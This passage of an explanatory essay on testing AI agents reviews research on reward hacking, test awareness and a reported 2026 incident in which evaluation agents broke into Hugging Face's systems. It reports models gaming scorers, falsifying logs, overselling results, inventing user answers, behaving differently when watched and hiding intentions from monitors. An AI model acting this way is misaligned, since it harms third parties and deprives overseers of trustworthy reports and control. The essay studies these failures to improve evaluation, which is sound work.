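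Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose holding back some of the measures too. The designer describes the intended good through a large family of requirements, trains the system on some of them, and tests it on others drawn at random from the same family. Each requirement has a loss between 0 and 1, a range of situations over which to average it, and a limit on that average. For example, a requirement might limit the average share of lines that overheat during heatwaves to 0.02. A system gets no credit for doing better than required, so it can't make up for failing one requirement by excelling at another. They call the approach Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, an established theory of how many examples a learner needs.

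Their first theorem says how large a test must be to compare a finished system's performance on the whole family with its performance on the requirements it trained on. They measure performance by the average squared violation, where a violation is the amount by which the average loss exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. To estimate the difference to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

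fresh requirements = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε²

examples per requirement = 1/ε

with both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ln(4/0.05) is about 4.38, which gives 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. The assessor also needs an equally large sample from the training requirements for comparison, so the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

A utility could simulate 70,120 days, but writing 3,506 requirements would take a lot of work, even with a language model to draft them. The test is also coarse. If the agent exceeded the limit on every fresh requirement by 0.3, the average squared violation would be only 0.09, and the test could not reliably tell that agent from one that met them all. Reducing the error to 0.01 with this method would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate method in the same paper needs many fewer examples,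 but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that in the worst case, the number of requirements has to grow just as fast with any method as the error shrinks.

An assessor who only wants to rule out widespread failure can use a much smaller test. They draw 60 requirements at random, try 35 examples of each, and reject the agent if its average loss exceeds the limit on any of them. An agent that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of the family's requirements has less than a 5% chance of passing, though an agent that only just meets its requirements may also fail through bad luck. Random sampling is likely to miss rare requirements, even when violating them would be disastrous. If one requirement in a thousand concerns cascading blackouts, a sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including it, so the utility should test that one every time.

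These guarantees hold for an agent that is already final when the assessor draws the requirements. If the utility retrains the agent on the requirements it failed, the assessor has to draw new ones for the next test.

The biggest limit is that the family of requirements must represent what people want. If nobody writes a requirement about heat, an agent that runs the lines hot can pass all 3,506. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a good family, and a large one helps little if most of its requirements are near-duplicates. One check would be to ask people who didn't help write it, such as line crews and residents, for 100 requirements of their own. If the agent fails 1% of the family but 15% of theirs, the family is probably too narrow.

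Even one private evaluation can expose shortcuts that raise an AI system's public score without improving its private one. In *Chasing the Public Score*, a user repeatedly pressed coding agents to improve their score on a public evaluation file that included the correct answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within 10 rounds.

### How often models game their tests

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have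 been harder. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

o3 also seemed to recognize that it was not doing what the user intended. When it was asked to write a fast program, it instead found the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that. METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

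METR then tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each wording. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with no added instruction, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. When the prompt said that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, o3 still planned to cheat in 70% of runs. Differences of two or three runs mean little, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

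Newer models still try to reward hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a May 2026 METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that have no honest solution, so any model that passes must have cheated. It found that frontier models frequently did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. In one task, which required searching a large log for certain records, o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 did the task honestly.

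Thaman tested 13 models and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Finding no cheating in 40 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

Reward hacking also occurs outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight test environments, five of which involve no coding. In one, a salesperson agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, and the test measures how much more often it omits the link with angry customers than with friendly ones. This comparison separates gaming from ordinary forgetfulness. A utility could similarly check whether its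 agent reports faults less often when they count against the agent's score.

Every frontier model in that study gamed its instructions at least sometimes in most of the environments. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

#### What training does

Reinforcement learning seems to make the problem worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-V3, but its later training relied on reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding environments and 43% elsewhere.

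These comparisons don't isolate a propensity to cheat. The models in a pair can differ in other parts of their training, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder environments to cheat. Still, the increase appeared in every pair.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models directly on flawed rewards. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, into text. Several of these worlds have both a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can also make them merely look watered. Without any special training, GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.3 in this world and a hidden score of 3.4.

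Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened this kind of gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were competent enough from the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Encouraging them to explore more didn't fix this.

The prompts didn't explain what each world was for, so some failures may have been misunderstandings. In a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. A related reasoning model reached 48.4 without that instruction.

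A good score can also result from a misunderstanding. In a world that tests whether agents accept interruption, the same reasoning model got an almost perfect hidden score. Its transcripts showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it. An assessor who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model lets people stop it.

#### Real work

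Tests written to tempt a model may exaggerate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric, and a second model argued against every finding of severe misconduct.

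Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe cases of agents weakening the monitoring or review of their work without permission, and 1.8% contained severe cases of overselling, where the agent misrepresented its success. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and recorded them all as the user's.

Two per cent is far below the rates in the most tempting tests, but at that rate a utility whose agent handled 50 jobs a day would see about one severe case a day. The study doesn't rank models, because each worked on a different set of jobs.

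### Whether more capable models do it more

ImpossibleBench found that stronger models generally cheated more, although Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception. He reports that the coding company Cursor found the same trend, except in GPT models. But SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark for long coding projects, found that more capable models did less reward hacking. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

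Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the tests. A more capable model is better at finding exploits but has less need of them. Suppose three models cheat only when they can't solve a task honestly, and then whenever they find a way:

| Model | Solves ordinary tasks honestly | Finds an exploit when stuck | Cheats on ordinary tasks | Cheats on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
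| Weak | 40% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Medium | 80% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Strong | 98% | 90% | 1.8% | 90% |

The strong model looks the safest of the three on ordinary tasks but the least safe on impossible ones. This fits Thaman's finding that apparently honest models cheated more when tasks got harder.

It can't be the whole explanation, because models also cheat when they aren't stuck. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The exceptions for particular model families also suggest that developers' training choices matter. An assessor shouldn't assume that the next model will be better or worse, and should include tasks that the model can't complete without cheating.

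### Goods that the task leaves out

An agent can also do harm without cheating, by sacrificing something its task doesn't mention. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) measured whether language models would use extra resources to avoid this. Nine models each drove two tractors on a simulated farm to harvest corn. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 extra units. The tractors had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

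Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks. The models could therefore use the controls and account for fuel penalties, so when they killed an animal, they did so by choice.

One version of the briefing said that the crew's score would include its morality, without defining the word or mentioning animals. Under this briefing, the share of animals killed ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers also tested six models with reasoning on both this version and one without the references to morality. Five of the six killed fewer than 6% of the animals when the briefing mentioned morality, and all six killed more than 84% when it didn't.

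The protection was fragile even with the moral briefing. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised the share of animals killed from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they were partly protecting the farmer's property.

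The models may have treated the farm as a game, although both briefings told them to act as though it was real. Even so, the results bear on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's hope that AI systems could fill the gaps in an objective by consulting wider norms. Most of the reasoning models could do this, but did so reliably only when the briefing asked them to. The detours needed to spare animals were not a good excuse for killing them, since GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the most corn while killing only three.

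A utility could run a similar test by offering its agent a repair that would cut off a fish farm and a more expensive one that wouldn't. Raising the price difference would show how much extra the agent will pay to spare the fish. If the agent will pay $2,000 extra when its briefing mentions the neighbours but nothing extra otherwise, someone editing the briefing could remove the protection by accident.

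### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research.

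The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a particular piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The scorer checked only the proof, not the method or any damage elsewhere.

The tasks also gave agents no safe way to stop without solving them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used in the way the task required. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved 198.

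Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the proof without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass their test. The scorer made no such check, so much of this effort could not have raised their scores.

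Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, as well as credentials for its messaging platform. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

This was mainly an objective gap, because the agents predicted the harm but their score did not count it. A better world model would not have prevented the attack, since some agents wrote that it was probably unauthorised and then continued, while others recognised the same thing and refused to take part. Agents also tried to create a measurement gap by looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Greenblatt (2026),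 one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is limited reassurance, because people depend on the same records as the scorer and can be misled by them even when that isn't the agents' aim.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. They covered only 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own account. Their figures are therefore estimates, but the main events are not in doubt.

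OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test what they could do. It later found that the instructions and software around its released products could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. The test therefore overstated the risk from those products, but it still caused real damage, so tests of very capable systems need the same precautions as releases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running such monitoring on these tests.

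### When the agent knows it is being tested

A system may behave well in a test because it thinks someone is checking. Suppose the grid agent loosens thresholds exactly when it believes nobody is watching. If it believes this 5% of the time in tests and 80% of the time in service, testers will estimate that it loosens thresholds 5% of the time, when the real rate in service is 80%. Running 10,000 more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 80%.

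Current models reason about how people grade and monitor them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces this habit through o3's training. During a stage aimed purely at capabilities, with no training on alignment tests, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase, because reasoning about oversight also increased in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

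Later training didn't reliably remove the model's habit of reasoning about graders. On an impossible coding task, the share of runs with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that tempted the model to falsify a log, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons on the log task or just stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

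This kind of reasoning is much rarer in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses. The low rate is reassuring about everyday conversations, but the difference suggests that models approach tests differently from real work.

An assessor can look for the difference by changing only what the agent believes about its grader. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained copies of o3 to hold different beliefs about what users and graders wanted. When users and graders wanted different things, the model favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as its original training progressed. The utility could give its grid agent the same fault twice, with a note saying once that an engineer will inspect the line and once that nobody will. Different behaviour would be a clear warning, but identical behaviour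 would be weaker evidence because the agent might not believe the notes.

Records of real work, like those Transluce used, avoid much of this problem because the agent is not in a test. But they show misconduct only after it has happened, so they can't replace testing before release.

### Repairs and their limits

The most direct repair is to make the scorer harder to exploit. Thaman restricted what agents could reach, among other changes, and exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed as many tasks. Restrictions work less well against agents that search for ways around them. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions, agents tried to get the same result with other commands. OpenAI had also tested its isolation, but its agents later found previously unknown flaws in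 it.

Developers can also reduce an agent's motive to cheat by rewarding it for reporting that a task is impossible. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. On an impossible task, even a 1% chance of cheating successfully is then worth more than an honest report. If a report earns 0.5 points, cheating has a higher expected score only when its chance of success is above 50%. But the agent would then also give up on solvable tasks that it had a 30% chance of solving. The developer should therefore reward only correct reports, which requires knowing which tasks are impossible. Including some tasks that developers have deliberately made impossible would help.

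OpenAI is now training its models to identify broken tasks and stop safely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that giving models a way to quit the task, or telling them not to exploit a specific flaw, substantially reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

#### Punishing what a monitor catches

Penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating risks teaching it to cheat more subtly. Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.5 points on average, an undetected cheat scores 1 and a detected cheat scores −1. If the monitor catches 90% of blatant cheating and 20% of subtle cheating, blatant cheating scores −0.8 on average and subtle cheating scores 0.6. Training then favours subtle cheating over honesty. If the agent goes from 100 blatant cheats a month to 100 subtle ones, the monitor's count falls from 90 to 20, and the developer may think the problem is nearly solved.

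METR warned of this in 2025, and Rogero cites experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scorer, which keeps the monitor's output out of the reward. Probes are also safer when used this way.

#### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A utility could therefore find its agent polite and honest in conversation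 even though the agent was still willing to disable an alarm.

One of the more successful remedies is inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. When the model exploits the scorer, it is following its instructions, so the reward doesn't teach it to disobey. The developers can also see which scorers are exploitable. Rogero notes that nobody has a good understanding of why the method works.

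It also has gaps. Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which found that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. The model also still learns the exploit, so a grid agent trained with permission to edit the simulator would know how to edit it. The utility would be relying on the agent to notice that the permission no longer applied.

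#### Checking after release

Whatever repairs the developers make, the utility still needs to inspect a random sample of the agent's real work. If 2% of jobs involve serious misconduct, a sample of 149 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At o3's rate of 0.7% on HCAST, the sample would need 427 jobs. These figures assume the inspector recognises every case of misconduct. An inspector who misses half the cases needs to check about twice as many jobs.

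The utility should repeat its tests whenever someone changes the agent's training, tools or instructions. In HarvestBench, adding four lines about driving a tractor made one model kill six times as many animals.
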